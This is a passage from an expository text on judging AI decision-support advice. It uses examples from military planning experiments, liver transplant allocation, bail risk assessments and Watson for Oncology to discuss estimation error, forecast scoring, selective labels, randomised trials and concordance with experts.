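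They also argue that small errors can flip a recommendation. Let Δ be the true difference in expected benefit between two treatments, and σ the typical size (standard deviation) of the error in estimating it. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the probability that the estimate favours the worse treatment is

Pr(wrong) = Φ(−Δ/σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. When the difference is twice the typical error, the estimate picks the worse treatment about 2% of the time. When it is half the typical error, this happens 31% of the time. In the flood table, South's scores add up to 20 and East's to 19. If those are the true totals and staff estimate each of the six scores with an independent error of about one point, they will put East ahead of South about 34% of the time. They will put West ahead of South only about 0.2% of the time.

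Sengupta and Panda think near-ties are common in medicine, such as when a doctor must decide whether to admit a borderline patient or whether to treat now or wait. They propose that software first remove any option that breaks a safety rule, then remove dominated options, and then treat differences too small to matter as ties. If more than one option is left, the software should look for information that could change the choice, ask the patient more about their priorities, or show every option left and explain when each would be best.

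A flip between two treatments does little harm if the real difference between them, Δ, is small, since the patient loses only Δ. But a doctor sees only the estimated difference, and when the error is large, the real difference can be large in either direction even if the estimate is small. In that case it is worth finding out more before choosing.

The formula also assumes that Δ has a true value. This makes sense when the error comes from a faulty blood test or a missing record. But if the patient has not yet decided how bad a stroke would be compared with years of daily pills, there may be no true Δ to estimate. The patient would still need to form a preference, however much the software's estimates improved.

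Relying only on orderings also has a drawback. Suppose one drug prevents many more deaths than another but causes slightly more nausea. Neither drug dominates the other, so a strict dominance check would return both, although almost every patient would choose the first. Sengupta and Panda's rule about small differences helps here, but someone has to decide what counts as small. Sengupta and Panda accept that numbers are useful where outcomes have a meaningful scale, and warn that minimax regret needs such a scale because it subtracts one value from another. Maximin has a similar problem in the flood table, where it compares a 5 for ease of evacuation with a 4 for water as if both columns used the same unit.

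### The DASH experiments

Military planners call a plan a "course of action". Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons does not cover AI systems that give commanders ranked courses of action, some of which are already in use. In 2025 the US Air Force began comparing AI tools with human planners in a series of experiments called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH).

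In the second experiment, DASH-2, six companies and an Air Force team had two weeks to build tools that choose a suitable weapon for each target. The AI tools produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while human staff took about 16 minutes to produce three, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). But Major General Robert Claude, a member of the group that ran the experiment, said some of the AI plans would not work because of subtle errors. He gave the example of a plan that chose a weapon with an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud, according to The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*.

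The Air Force's account was more positive. Henley wrote in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* that the software was about as accurate as the human planners, and that changing one algorithm would have raised one tool's share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. Two of the companies' tools each produced over 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. Of 6,000 solutions, 1,800 would be invalid at 70% validity and 600 at 90%. Someone with enough expertise to notice that a sensor cannot see through cloud would have to find the invalid ones, which could use up much of the time the software saved.

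In September 2025, DASH-3 covered a wider range of problems, such as planning an airstrike, rerouting aircraft from a damaged base and protecting a disabled Navy vessel. The human planners came from the United States, Canada and Britain. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the best AI tool reached 97% "viability and tactical validity", compared with 48% for the humans. The AI tools produced plans in less than a minute, while the humans took about 19 minutes.

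These percentages are hard to interpret because Henley does not name the people who rated the plans, define "viability" or "tactical validity", or give the number of plans behind each figure. Henley also does not say whether the raters knew which plans came from a machine. Knowing this can influence a rating in either direction, and hiding the source would take some work, because a plan typed by a person in a hurry probably looks different from one formatted by software. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, does not supply these details in his interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. A fuller report would also include inter-rater agreement, a measure of how often separate raters reach the same verdict on the same plan.

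The 97% is also the score of the best tool, which the Air Force singled out for that score, while the 48% describes the human planners in general. Picking the highest of several scores makes a tool look better than it is. Suppose seven tools each produce valid plans 80% of the time, and raters judge 20 plans from each. The top tool would score about 91% on average by luck alone. Luck is unlikely to explain a 49-percentage-point gap unless the raters saw very few plans, but a buyer would still want to know how the other tools did.

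Ohlund gave several more reasons for caution. The organisers had deliberately put the human planners under stress and given them problems outside their normal training. Most knew air operations but also had to plan for space, cyber and electronic warfare, and one was an enlisted airman with two years' training. Humans and machines received the same briefing of about 20 pages, and the humans forgot or misremembered parts of it. The company behind the best tool had cleaned up every spreadsheet and converted all the written guidance for its software. The result suggests that a well-prepared tool can beat people who are under pressure and working with unfamiliar material, which is useful to know because both conditions are common in war. It is much weaker evidence of how the tool would compare with an experienced staff doing its usual job.

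Weather had caused trouble in DASH-2, but the simulation used in the experiments could not fully model it. In DASH-3, staff added effects such as airfield closures by hand. The 97% figure is therefore weak evidence that the developers had solved the kind of problem Claude described.

### Why viability is not merit

A plan is viable if it could work. Viability is similar to the feasibility of a delivery route, and raters can judge it one plan at a time. Merit is how good a plan is compared with the others, and it depends on what the commander wants.

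Suppose two plans would both destroy a missile launcher. One sends aircraft tonight and puts two crews at serious risk. The other waits two days for drones, and in that time the launcher may fire on a port. Even if every rater marked both plans as viable, the commander would still have to choose between them. In *4-58 COA Eval Criteria*, from a Marine Corps University planning course, the commander sets the evaluation criteria before the staff test the plans in a war game. The criteria include speed, risk, supplies, political considerations and likely casualties on the commander's own side. The published results of DASH-2 and DASH-3 contain no ratings on criteria like these.

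A higher rate of viable plans does not guarantee a better choice. If human planners produce two plans that fail and one that is excellent, the commander can use the excellent one, provided that somebody spots the failures. An AI tool might produce ten viable plans that are all worse than that one. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part in DASH-3, described some of the AI outputs as "about 80% solutions" that gave planners a good starting point. That is useful, but the 97% figure does not measure how good a starting point the plans provide.

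Producing more plans can also distort the comparison. In a method taught in Marine Corps University's *6-16 Rank Comparison*, staff rank the plans on each criterion and add up the ranks, and the plan with the lowest total wins. Suppose plan A beats plan B on two of three criteria. A's ranks of 1, 1 and 2 total 4, and B's ranks of 2, 2 and 1 total 5, so A wins. If staff then add plans C and D, which are worse than B on every criterion but better than A on the third, A drops to fourth on that criterion and its total rises to 6. B still has 5 and now wins, although neither A nor B has changed.

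Staff do add weak plans in practice. In *Risk-Decision Methodology* (2025), Brender, a retired US Army major who has taught military planning, writes that staffs are used to producing the plan they were told to produce, "with two throwaways". An AI tool that returns ten plans may also include weak ones without anyone intending it. In this example, removing the dominated plans C and D before ranking puts A back in first place.

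Later experiments have continued to emphasise speed and quantity. In May 2026 the Air Force linked several AI tools to identify possible threats, match weapons or other capabilities to them and then generate plans. Ohlund said in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* that early results showed faster decisions and the potential for many more "viable options", though the analysis was not finished. One captain's team completed five or six assignments in the time it had needed for one. Ohlund has since said in Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* that the experiments are moving towards problems in which people must weigh trade-offs "when there is no perfect answer". A viability rate will be a poor measure of who handles such problems well.

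### Testing the parts of a military plan

A military plan contains many predictions, and some are much easier to test than others. *AI for Military Decision-Making* (Probasco, Toner and colleagues, 2025), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), distinguishes predictions that rest on physical laws from those about how people will act. Engineers can predict where a ballistic missile will land because they understand its flight and can compare the prediction with test launches. They can test simulations of tanks, planes and ships in a similar way. Weather also follows physical laws, and forecasters have enormous amounts of data about it, but their forecasts are reliable for only about a week.

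Predictions about people are harder to test because nobody can observe their intentions directly, and the events that matter may be rare. A model could learn from a few hundred uprisings at most. An enemy also hides its best weapons and plants false information. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) cites research showing that few models of battles have been adequately validated unless they were based on physics. Commanders still use the others. Probasco and colleagues think such models can help people structure a decision and question their assumptions, but warn against relying on them too much.

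More data would not remove all the uncertainty. Probasco and colleagues compare predicting an enemy's next move to guessing an opponent's move in rock, paper, scissors. A predictable player will lose, so a good player tries not to have a pattern. If an AI system predicts an enemy's actions accurately, the enemy may suspect that it has learned their habits and change them, which could make the system's later predictions wrong.

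In the plan to send aircraft against the missile launcher tonight, staff can check whether the aircraft have enough fuel and can arrive together, and whether their weapons work in cloud. They can use trials on a test range to estimate the chance that a weapon destroys a launcher. They cannot test in the same way whether the enemy will move the launcher after detecting the aircraft, or will retaliate against a city. A single figure for a plan's chance of success combines these predictions, so a commander should ask for them separately.

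The line between physical and human predictions is not always clear. A perfect calculation of whether a missile will hit may still be useless if the intelligence about the target's position is wrong. People can also be quite predictable in large numbers and ordinary circumstances. Models of shopping, traffic and supply chains worked well until the COVID-19 pandemic changed people's habits in 2020.

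Much routine staff work can be only partly checked. In *Beyond Targeting*, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) suggest using AI to plan ammunition deliveries to artillery units. Staff could check the loads and driving times, but how much ammunition a unit will need tomorrow depends partly on the enemy. *Beyond Targeting* also reports that a US Army corps using an AI system called Maven needed 20 people in 2022 for targeting work that had taken 2,000 in 2003. This large saving in labour, like the speed of the DASH tools, does not measure how good the decisions were.

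Staff can compare plans without predicting the enemy's reaction. They can list the reactions they consider possible and estimate how each plan would do against each one, using a table like the one for the flood, with reactions as the columns. If one plan does at least as well as another against every reaction, and better against some, they can drop the weaker plan. From the remaining plans, they can use maximin to choose the one whose worst outcome is least bad, or minimax regret to choose the one whose largest shortfall, compared with the best plan for each reaction, is smallest. These results hold only for the reactions on the list, so it helps to have someone outside the planning team look for missing ones.

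## Judging advice by its outcomes

Once a commander has carried out a plan, the staff can see how it turned out, but one result is weak evidence of whether the decision was good. A plan with a 90% chance of success still fails one time in ten, and a reckless plan sometimes succeeds by luck.

Outcome bias is the tendency to let a known result affect how we judge the decision that led to it. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), the psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Hershey told students about a 55-year-old man with chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy by five years, but 8% of patients die from the operation. His doctor decided to go ahead. Students rated the decision more highly when told that the man had survived than when told that he had died, although the doctor knew the same facts in both versions. Students who were asked said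 that outcomes should not affect such ratings.

An outcome gives some evidence about a decision when the odds are in doubt. Suppose an AI system estimated a patient's risk of death at 8%, but the true risk might have been 16%. A death is twice as likely if the risk is 16%, so it doubles the odds that the system's estimate was too low. If the patient survives, those odds hardly change, because the chance of survival is 92% with the lower risk and 84% with the higher one. The hospital would need to follow many patients to find out which figure was right.

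Even then, nobody would know whether the operation was the better choice for this man, because nobody can see how he would have done on tablets instead. If he survives, he might have lived just as long without the operation.

### Scoring probabilities over many cases

Forecasts are easier to judge in large numbers than one at a time. In 1950 the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a score for probability forecasts. Each outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and the score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome. Lower scores are better, and 0 is perfect.

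Suppose an AI system gives three roads a 90%, 60% and 20% chance of flooding by midnight. The first road floods and the other two stay dry. The Brier score is

((0.9 − 1)² + (0.6 − 0)² + (0.2 − 0)²) / 3 = (0.01 + 0.36 + 0.04) / 3 ≈ 0.14

A system that always answered 50% would score 0.25. Most of the penalty comes from the second road, but its 60% forecast was not necessarily a mistake, because four in ten roads with that forecast should stay dry. The relief coordinator can check this after several hundred forecasts by counting how many of the roads rated at about 60% flooded.

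When the penalty is the squared difference between forecast and outcome, forecasting the true probability gives the lowest average penalty. If a road has a 60% chance of flooding, the penalty averages 0.24 for a forecast of 60% and 0.33 for an exaggerated forecast of 90%. With only three roads, though, a system that exaggerates can easily score better by luck.

The Brier score measures only the predictions in a recommendation, not its priorities. It also penalizes forecasts that are too high and too low equally, although a coordinator may much prefer a false alarm to a missed flood. If crews pile up sandbags because of a 90% flood forecast and the sandbags keep the road dry, the system gets a bad score even though its warning was useful.

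### Outcomes that nobody records

Some decisions change the outcome, as laying sandbags does, and others prevent anyone from recording it. When a judge holds a defendant until trial, no one can observe what the defendant would have done if released. Similarly, a company learns how well people work only if it hires them, and a hospital learns how patients respond to a drug only if doctors prescribe it. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) called this the selective labels problem.

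Cases with missing outcomes usually differ from those with recorded outcomes. Suppose 100 defendants look identical in the court's database. The judge notices that 50 of them have brought relatives who promise to get them to court, and releases those 50. Five fail to return, so the database shows a failure rate of 10%. Of the 50 the judge held, 25 would have failed to return if released. An AI system trained on the database will predict a 10% risk for everyone and may recommend releasing them all, but the failure rate would then be 30%. Adding more records from the same judge would not correct the error.

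Lakkaraju and colleagues found a partial way around this when a court assigns cases to judges at random. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict one releases 80. The outcomes of the lenient judge's 90 are all known. From these 90, the AI system selects the 10 it considers riskiest, who would be held as well. If fewer of the remaining 80 failed to return than of the strict judge's 80, the system chose better than the strict judge at that release rate. The outcomes of the 10 people whom even the lenient judge held are unknown, so the method cannot test a system that would release some of them.

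### The Transplant Benefit Score

Since 2018 the UK has used predicted outcomes to decide who is offered many of its donated livers. Before then, the local transplant centre was usually offered a liver first and gave it to its sickest suitable patient. *The new National Liver Offering Scheme*, a set of NHS Blood and Transplant slides explaining the change to hospital staff, describes the replacement, a national ranking by Transplant Benefit Score. A computer combines 21 facts about each patient, such as age, blood results and tumour size, with seven about the donor, such as age and cause of death. One statistical model predicts the patient's survival without a transplant, and another predicts survival with this liver. The patient with the largest difference between the two predictions gets the first offer.

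Some patients, including those whose livers have suddenly failed, get priority over the patients in this ranking. The score applies only to livers from donors who died from brain injuries. Transplant centres still choose who receives a liver from a donor whose heart had stopped. These donors provide about half of all donated livers, according to the British Liver Trust, a patient charity.

Each prediction is the area under the first five years of a survival curve, which gives the share of similar patients still alive at each point in time. This area equals the average time those patients live within the five years. Suppose that, without a transplant, half the patients die at one year and the rest live past five. The average is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 5 = 3 years. If 90% live past five years with the liver and 10% die during surgery, the average is 4.5 years. The benefit is the difference of 1.5 years,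 or about 550 days.

Selective labels affect both models. Researchers can observe survival after a transplant only in patients who had one. Once patients receive a liver, researchers can no longer observe how long they would have lived without it, and patients often receive one because their doctors thought they were close to death. Statisticians can adjust for the blood results in the registry, but not for something that only the doctor noticed.

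The scheme's designers compared four ways of allocating livers by simulating 2013, when 1,287 patients joined the waiting list and 629 donors gave livers. Of these, "need" gives the liver to the patient who would die soonest without it, "utility" to the one who would live longest with it, and "benefit" to the one whose life it would extend the most.

| Rule | Died or became too ill for a transplant | Patient-years of survival |
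|---|---|---|
| Existing system | 93 | 4,581 |
| Need | 48 | 5,187 |
| Utility | 95 | 4,779 |
| Benefit | 48 | 5,262 |

NHS Blood and Transplant concluded that ranking by benefit could save 45 lives a year on the waiting list. The table shows that ranking by need did just as well on deaths and nearly as well on survival. The 75 extra patient-years under the benefit rule come to about three weeks for each patient on the list. Ranking by utility did badly, presumably because many patients who would do best after a transplant could also have lived a long time without one.

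Patients who received a liver only in the simulation had no real outcome after a transplant, so the patient-years are partly based on predictions. Any error in the models that ranked the patients could also have made the ranking look better than it was.

### What happened after 2018

*Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* (Allen, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) reports that deaths on the waiting list fell significantly in the first two years of benefit-based offering. Patients lived longer from the day they joined the list, and survival after a transplant did not get worse. Allocation shifted from younger to older patients, and death rates evened out across the age groups.

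Later figures are less clear. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* of October 2025 reports that 10% to 11% of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list in the three years before the scheme. That share has ranged from 6% to 12% in the periods since. One-year survival after a transplant has not changed significantly. The pandemic, which temporarily closed several transplant centres, makes later years hard to compare with earlier ones.

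A before-and-after comparison also cannot show how much of the improvement came from the score, because the UK introduced the score and the national list at the same time. In *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, Narayanan, Wang and colleagues suspect that the gains came from a better measure of need, the national list, or both. They doubt that predicting survival after a transplant helped much, because the prediction for most groups of patients is about 4.5 years, and the maximum is five.

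### Wrong predictions and disputed aims

The best-known criticism of the score is that adding cancer to a patient's record makes them less likely to be offered a liver, because it raises their predicted survival without a transplant. Attia, Rowe and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, a letter to *The Lancet*, by adding a tumour to the records of simulated patients with chronic liver disease. A small tumour roughly doubled predicted survival and a large one raised it by about half, when both should have shortened it.

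In the scheme's first three years, excluding its suspension during the pandemic, cancer patients rarely received livers through the score. They were 1.58 times as likely as patients with liver disease alone to leave the list because they had died or deteriorated. The scheme used separate models for patients with and without cancer. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that this may be the cause, since the patients with cancer may have been healthier in other ways. A model can describe each group correctly and still produce an absurd estimate of how a tumour affects a particular patient.

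This complaint is about prediction. People who want to maximise survival and people who want to help the sickest first should both want the predictions fixed, and data can show whether a fix works. NHS Blood and Transplant updated the models in October 2022, before the letter appeared but after the period it covers. In April 2025, seven patient organisations still had to ask whether the change had helped cancer patients as intended. Their joint statement, PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), also called for outside experts to review the calculation and for it to be published in a form patients could understand.

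The complaint about age is partly about prediction and partly about aims. The BBC's *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants* reports that younger patients wait an average of 156 days longer than those over 60. Among about 1,800 patients assessed in Edinburgh, the score's models predicted a median survival without a transplant of 263 days for those aged 60 or over and 861 days for those aged 25 to 49. Predicted survival with a transplant was almost the same for the two groups, at 1,599 and 1,573 days. The older patients' median benefit was therefore nearly twice as high, although the two groups were equally ill according to a standard blood-test score.

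Follow-up can test whether older patients die that much sooner without a transplant, but even perfect predictions would leave the five-year limit in place. Suppose a 30-year-old would live three years without a transplant and 40 with one, and a 65-year-old would live one year without and 12 with. The transplant adds 37 years for the younger patient and 11 for the older. If only the first five years count, it adds two years for the younger patient and four for the older, so the older patient gets the liver.

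A patient group warned about this effect in 2015, three years before the scheme began. According to Narayanan and colleagues, the developers chose a five-year limit because they had only five years of data. More data could now make a longer limit possible. However, somebody has to decide whether a year of life in 2060 should count as much as one in 2027, and a 65-year-old could reasonably object to a rule that adds up every future year and so nearly always favors the young.

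NHS Blood and Transplant disputes the stronger claim that young adults cannot get a liver through the score. It told Narayanan and colleagues that 133 people aged 17 to 39 had received one through the score in three years, and that another 285 had received livers by other routes. These figures refute that claim, but they do not show whether younger patients get a fair share.

Other complaints are almost entirely about the score's aims. The score counts days of survival but not their quality. In the joint statement to the review, one patient described more than three years on the list, too ill by the second year to work or do anything but sleep on the sofa. The seven organisations want quality of life to count, but how it should count is less obvious. Giving priority to people whose lives are worst now would help this patient, but counting the quality of the years after a transplant, as some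 health systems do when they compare treatments, can put disabled people lower on the list.

People may also object to a prediction that is accurate. *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?* (Drezga‐Kleiminger, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 172 UK adults, randomly split into two groups. In one group, 69.8% found it acceptable to lower a patient's priority because of a prediction that the patient would not take the necessary medicine. In the other, 91.9% found it acceptable to do so because of a prediction unrelated to behaviour. Most people thought it right to consider future drinking (76.5%), but few thought the same of future crime (24.7%) or contribution to society (21.2%). Better data on reoffending would not address the objection of people who thought crime irrelevant to who gets a liver.

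An official review of the scheme has since taken up both kinds of complaint. Its 2025 draft recommended a score based on need that would also include quality of life and more clinical factors. It said that the score should not use age without adjustment, and that patients should be able to appeal. PSC Support, a charity for people with a bile duct disease that often begins in early adulthood, welcomed these proposals in its response, *NLOS*. But the charity agreed with the draft that no validated tool exists for measuring quality of life in this setting, and complained that changes agreed earlier had not been implemented after more than five years.

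In December 2025 the transplant service's medical director announced that the review was complete. According to Manas (2025), in *Medical Director Bulletin*, Ian Rowe, one of the doctors who wrote the letter about cancer, would help lead the implementation of its recommendations. Statisticians at NHS Blood and Transplant have been examining what effects the recommendations would have. The allocation policy that took effect in October 2025, NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), still ranks patients by benefit, though with 16 facts about the patient and six about the donor. If the 2013 simulation is roughly right, ranking by need instead would lose few patient-years, at least within the period it covered.

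### Randomising access to advice

A randomised trial avoids the main weakness of comparing results before and after a change. Researchers randomly assign people to get the AI system's advice or not, then compare the two groups' results. On average the groups are alike in every other respect, so a large enough difference is probably due to the advice. Researchers don't have to judge whether any single recommendation was right, or know what would otherwise have happened to any one person.

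*Experimental evaluation of algorithm-assisted human decision-making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) describes a trial of the Public Safety Assessment in Dane County, Wisconsin. The assessment uses a defendant's age and criminal history to score the risks of missing a court date and committing a new crime, each from 1 to 6, and adds a warning flag for violent crime. In nearly 1,900 cases, chance determined whether the judge saw the assessment before deciding on bail. Seeing it made little difference overall, and the judge released about three quarters of defendants without cash bail in both groups. There were some signs that the assessment led to milder decisions for women and stricter ones for high-risk men, but the researchers treated these as preliminary.

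In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues used the same trial to test whether the judge's decisions became more accurate. A judge can err by releasing someone who goes on to commit a crime, or by demanding bail from someone who would not have committed one. The court never observes the second kind of mistake, but a trial can show whether it became more common.

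Suppose there are 1,000 defendants in each group. Without the assessment, the judge releases 750 without bail, of whom 150 commit a new crime and 600 do not. With it, the judge releases 735 without bail, of whom 145 commit a new crime and 590 do not. Let F be the number in each group who would commit no new crime if released without bail. F is unknown, but randomisation should make it about the same in both groups. The judge needlessly demanded bail from F − 600 people without the assessment and from F − 590 with it. Whatever F is, the assessment led to 10 more needless demands for bail and five fewer crimes.

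In the real data, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant improvement in the judge's accuracy. They also estimated that following the assessment automatically would have led to worse decisions than leaving them to the judge. The trial covered one court in one county, so another judge might have used the same scores better.

Business advice is even harder to judge, since two sensible advisers could tell the same shopkeeper to do opposite things. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2023) describes a test of AI business advice with 640 small-business owners in Kenya. One group could ask for advice over WhatsApp from a mentor built on GPT-4, then among the strongest language models. The other received a standard business guide. The researchers tracked both groups' revenue and profits over five months.

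They found no average effect, but owners whose businesses had been doing well before the trial did just over 15% better with the AI mentor, while those who had been struggling did about 8% worse. An expert panel could have approved every message the mentor sent and still missed this loss, because it depended on which owners asked for help, what they asked about and how they used the answers. Current models may well give better advice, but only a new trial would show whether struggling owners now benefit.

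Some systems are hard to test this way. Patients on the liver list compete for the same organs, so a liver given to someone in one group is no longer available to the other. A trial would also need about 3,800 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 12% to 10% in deaths and removals within a year. Only 932 adults joined the routine list in 2024/25, according to NHS Blood and Transplant, so recruiting enough patients would take more than eight years.

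### Agreeing on what to measure

A trial also needs an outcome measure, so some of the argument about values moves to an earlier stage, when the measure is chosen. Profit is a fairly uncontroversial goal for a small business, although an owner might accept less of it to keep a cousin employed, and five months may be too short for an investment to pay off. In a court, people disagree about how many needless demands for bail are worth accepting to prevent a crime. A trial of the liver score could count deaths on the waiting list, years of life or quality of life, and the best rule might depend on which measure is used.

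People do not always have to agree on how to weigh different outcomes before they can learn from a trial. If one system does better on every measure that anyone cares about, they can choose it without agreeing on weights. If the measures conflict, the researchers can report the size of the trade-off. In the invented court example, the assessment caused two extra needless demands for bail for every crime it prevented. Whether someone should favour using it depends on whether they think preventing one crime matters more than avoiding two such demands.

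Researchers should choose the measures before they see any results, with help from the people the decisions affect. Otherwise a developer can try a dozen measures and publish the one on which its system did best. For the liver scheme, researchers should decide how to count a year spent too ill to work before anyone knows which patients that choice would move up the list.

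## Agreement with experts

Because outcomes can take years to arrive, and some never do, developers often compare an AI system's advice with experts' advice in the same cases. The share of cases in which the two match is called concordance. If an AI system recommends the same treatment that a hospital's cancer specialists choose for 90 of 100 patients, its concordance is 90%. Developers also use agreement with people to check AI judges, the language models that score other systems' outputs.

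Concordance is quick to measure, and a low figure is a useful warning, but the result depends on what counts as a match. *Use and accuracy of decision support systems using artificial intelligence*, a review of tools for treating cancer, includes a lung cancer system whose advice matched the recorded treatment in 57% of cases when only exact matches were counted, and in 79% when partial matches were included.

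It also matters whether the experts have already seen the advice. In the same review, breast cancer teams' decisions matched those of the OncoDoc2 program 72.9% of the time when they didn't use it and 93.4% when they did. The higher figure partly measures how persuasive the program was, though the change may be an improvement if the program reminded doctors of sound guidelines they had overlooked.

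### Correcting for chance

Two people who accept most recommendations will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, measures how far their agreement exceeds what chance would produce. Suppose two doctors review the same 100 recommendations from an AI system:

| | Second doctor accepts | Second doctor rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doctor accepts | 60 | 15 | 75 |
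| First doctor rejects | 10 | 15 | 25 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

They agree on 60 + 15 = 75 recommendations, so their observed agreement is 0.75. The first doctor accepts 75% of the recommendations and the second accepts 70%. If their verdicts had nothing to do with each other, they would both accept 0.75 × 0.70 = 0.525 of the recommendations and both reject 0.25 × 0.30 = 0.075. Chance agreement is the sum of the two, 0.60. Then

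κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.75 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.375

Kappa is 1 when two people always agree, 0 when they agree as often as chance would predict, and negative when they agree less often than that. These doctors got a little over a third of the way from chance to complete agreement.

Kappa depends on how common each verdict is. Suppose two other doctors each accept 90 of 100 recommendations and agree on 86. Chance agreement is now 0.82, so kappa is only 0.22, although these doctors agree more often than the first pair. The low figure reflects a real problem, because each doctor rejected ten recommendations but only three were the same. If the AI system sometimes recommends something dangerous, those are the cases on which the hospital would most want its doctors to agree.

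A high kappa doesn't show that anyone is right. Two doctors who trained under the same teacher may agree completely and share the teacher's mistakes.

### Watson for Oncology

In the 2010s IBM sold a system called Watson for Oncology, which ranked treatments for cancer patients. Doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer hospital in New York, helped train it. IBM promoted the system with studies of how often its recommendations matched those of tumour boards, groups of specialists who meet to agree on patients' treatment.

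One of these studies covered 638 breast cancer cases at a Manipal hospital in Bangalore. According to IBM's *Putting Watson to the Test for Cancer Care*, Watson's recommendations matched 73% of the decisions the board had made about two years earlier. When the board reviewed the cases again in light of newer research, concordance rose to 90%, and IBM took this as a sign that Watson had kept up with the science. The study later appeared in a journal as Somashekhar, Sepúlveda and colleagues, *Watson for Oncology and breast cancer treatment recommendations*, which gave the concordance after the second review as 93%. At least three of its eleven authors worked for IBM or had done so. Coiera (2018) called this result impressive in a *Journal Review* commentary, which he opened by asking how readers should interpret such research.

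A second review can raise concordance by itself if the board reconsiders only the cases in which it disagreed with the software, because changes of mind can then only add matches. The definition of a match was also generous. *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* (Jie, Zhiying and Li, 2021), which covers nine studies and 2,463 patients, counted a match if Watson had put the board's choice in either its "Recommended" or its "For consideration" group. Under this definition, software that listed every reasonable treatment as worth considering would match almost any board without helping it choose.

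HMP Global Learning Network, a medical news publisher, reported concordance of 80% for cancers that had not spread and 45% for those that had, both below the overall 90%. Every cancer belongs to one of these two groups, so the figures cannot average 90%. They would average the original 73% if about one patient in five had a cancer that had spread.

IBM's explanation for the 45% was that "Watson wasn't wrong" and that the doctors had overridden sound recommendations because of the patient's circumstances. The IBM doctor who wrote this described a patient who wanted to avoid nausea and hair loss before her daughter's wedding. Some of the mismatches may well have had similar reasons. But if matches count in the software's favour and mismatches are always attributed to the patient's circumstances, no concordance figure can count against the software.

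Concordance also varied between countries. IBM's *A Trusted Treatment Option from Watson* gives 96% for lung cancer in Bangalore but 49% for some stomach cancers at a South Korean hospital, which IBM attributed to differences in guidelines and available drugs. *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence* reports that cost was the main reason for disagreement in one Chinese review. These figures therefore partly measured how closely each hospital's practice resembled Memorial Sloan Kettering's.

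In 2018 the medical news site STAT obtained internal IBM slides that described "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations". According to STAT's *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show* (2018), the slides attributed these largely to Watson's training. IBM and Memorial Sloan Kettering had used a small number of invented patients, and the recommendations reflected the expertise of a few specialists for each type of cancer. Healthcare Dive reports that Andrew Norden, an IBM executive and co-author of the Bangalore study, had presented the slides in June and July 2017. The slides quoted a doctor at Jupiter, a Florida hospital that IBM had featured in its publicity, who complained that the hospital had bought the product for marketing and could not use it for most cases.

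IBM told Fortune (2018) that STAT's account was inaccurate and out of date, and that 230 hospitals used its cancer and genomics products. Fortune reported that no patients had been harmed.

A system can have high concordance and still give unsafe advice. At 93%, Watson and the Bangalore board would have differed on about 45 of the 638 patients. A potentially fatal mistake counts as one mismatch, the same as a disagreement over two similar drugs. To tell harmless mismatches from dangerous ones, doctors would have had to examine those 45 cases and judge how much harm each recommendation could have done.

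### A tool that beat every radiologist

Managers who piloted five AI tools at a large health care organisation had to interpret similarly impressive figures. Sarah Lebovitz, Hila Lifshitz-Assaf and Natalia Levina observed them and describe one case in detail in MIT Sloan Management Review. An AI tool labelled mammograms "likely cancer" or "likely benign", and it had outperformed every participating radiologist in its developers' tests.

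The managers then found out that the correct answers had come from a panel of radiologists, whom the developers had asked to judge each case from a single mammogram, the tool's only input. The accepted standard for this diagnosis is a biopsy, together with the patient's later health. When a biopsy is not advisable, radiologists compare images from several appointments, may order an ultrasound, and consider the patient's age and family history. The managers thought validating a diagnosis on one mammogram would be dangerous, and decided to work with their own data scientists on a new tool with better labels.

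When experts supply the answers, a tool can outscore every expert without finding more cancers. This can happen because a tool trained on a panel's verdicts can learn to predict them better than another radiologist does. If the panel misses a faint tumour that a biopsy would have revealed, a tool that also misses it is marked correct, and a radiologist who spots it is marked wrong.

Lebovitz and her co-authors do not say how much of each tool's poor performance in the pilots came from its labels. Tools can also fail because a hospital's patients or scanners differ from those the developers used. A better standard is not always available. A biopsy can check a diagnosis of breast cancer, but experts have no agreed method for checking where someone has drawn the edge of a brain tumour.

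Hiring is somewhere in between. Developers commonly count candidates as good if they passed all the interviews, so the tool learns to agree with interviewers. Developers could instead count candidates who did the job well for several years, but this takes longer to measure and leaves out everyone the company rejected.

### Why experts disagree

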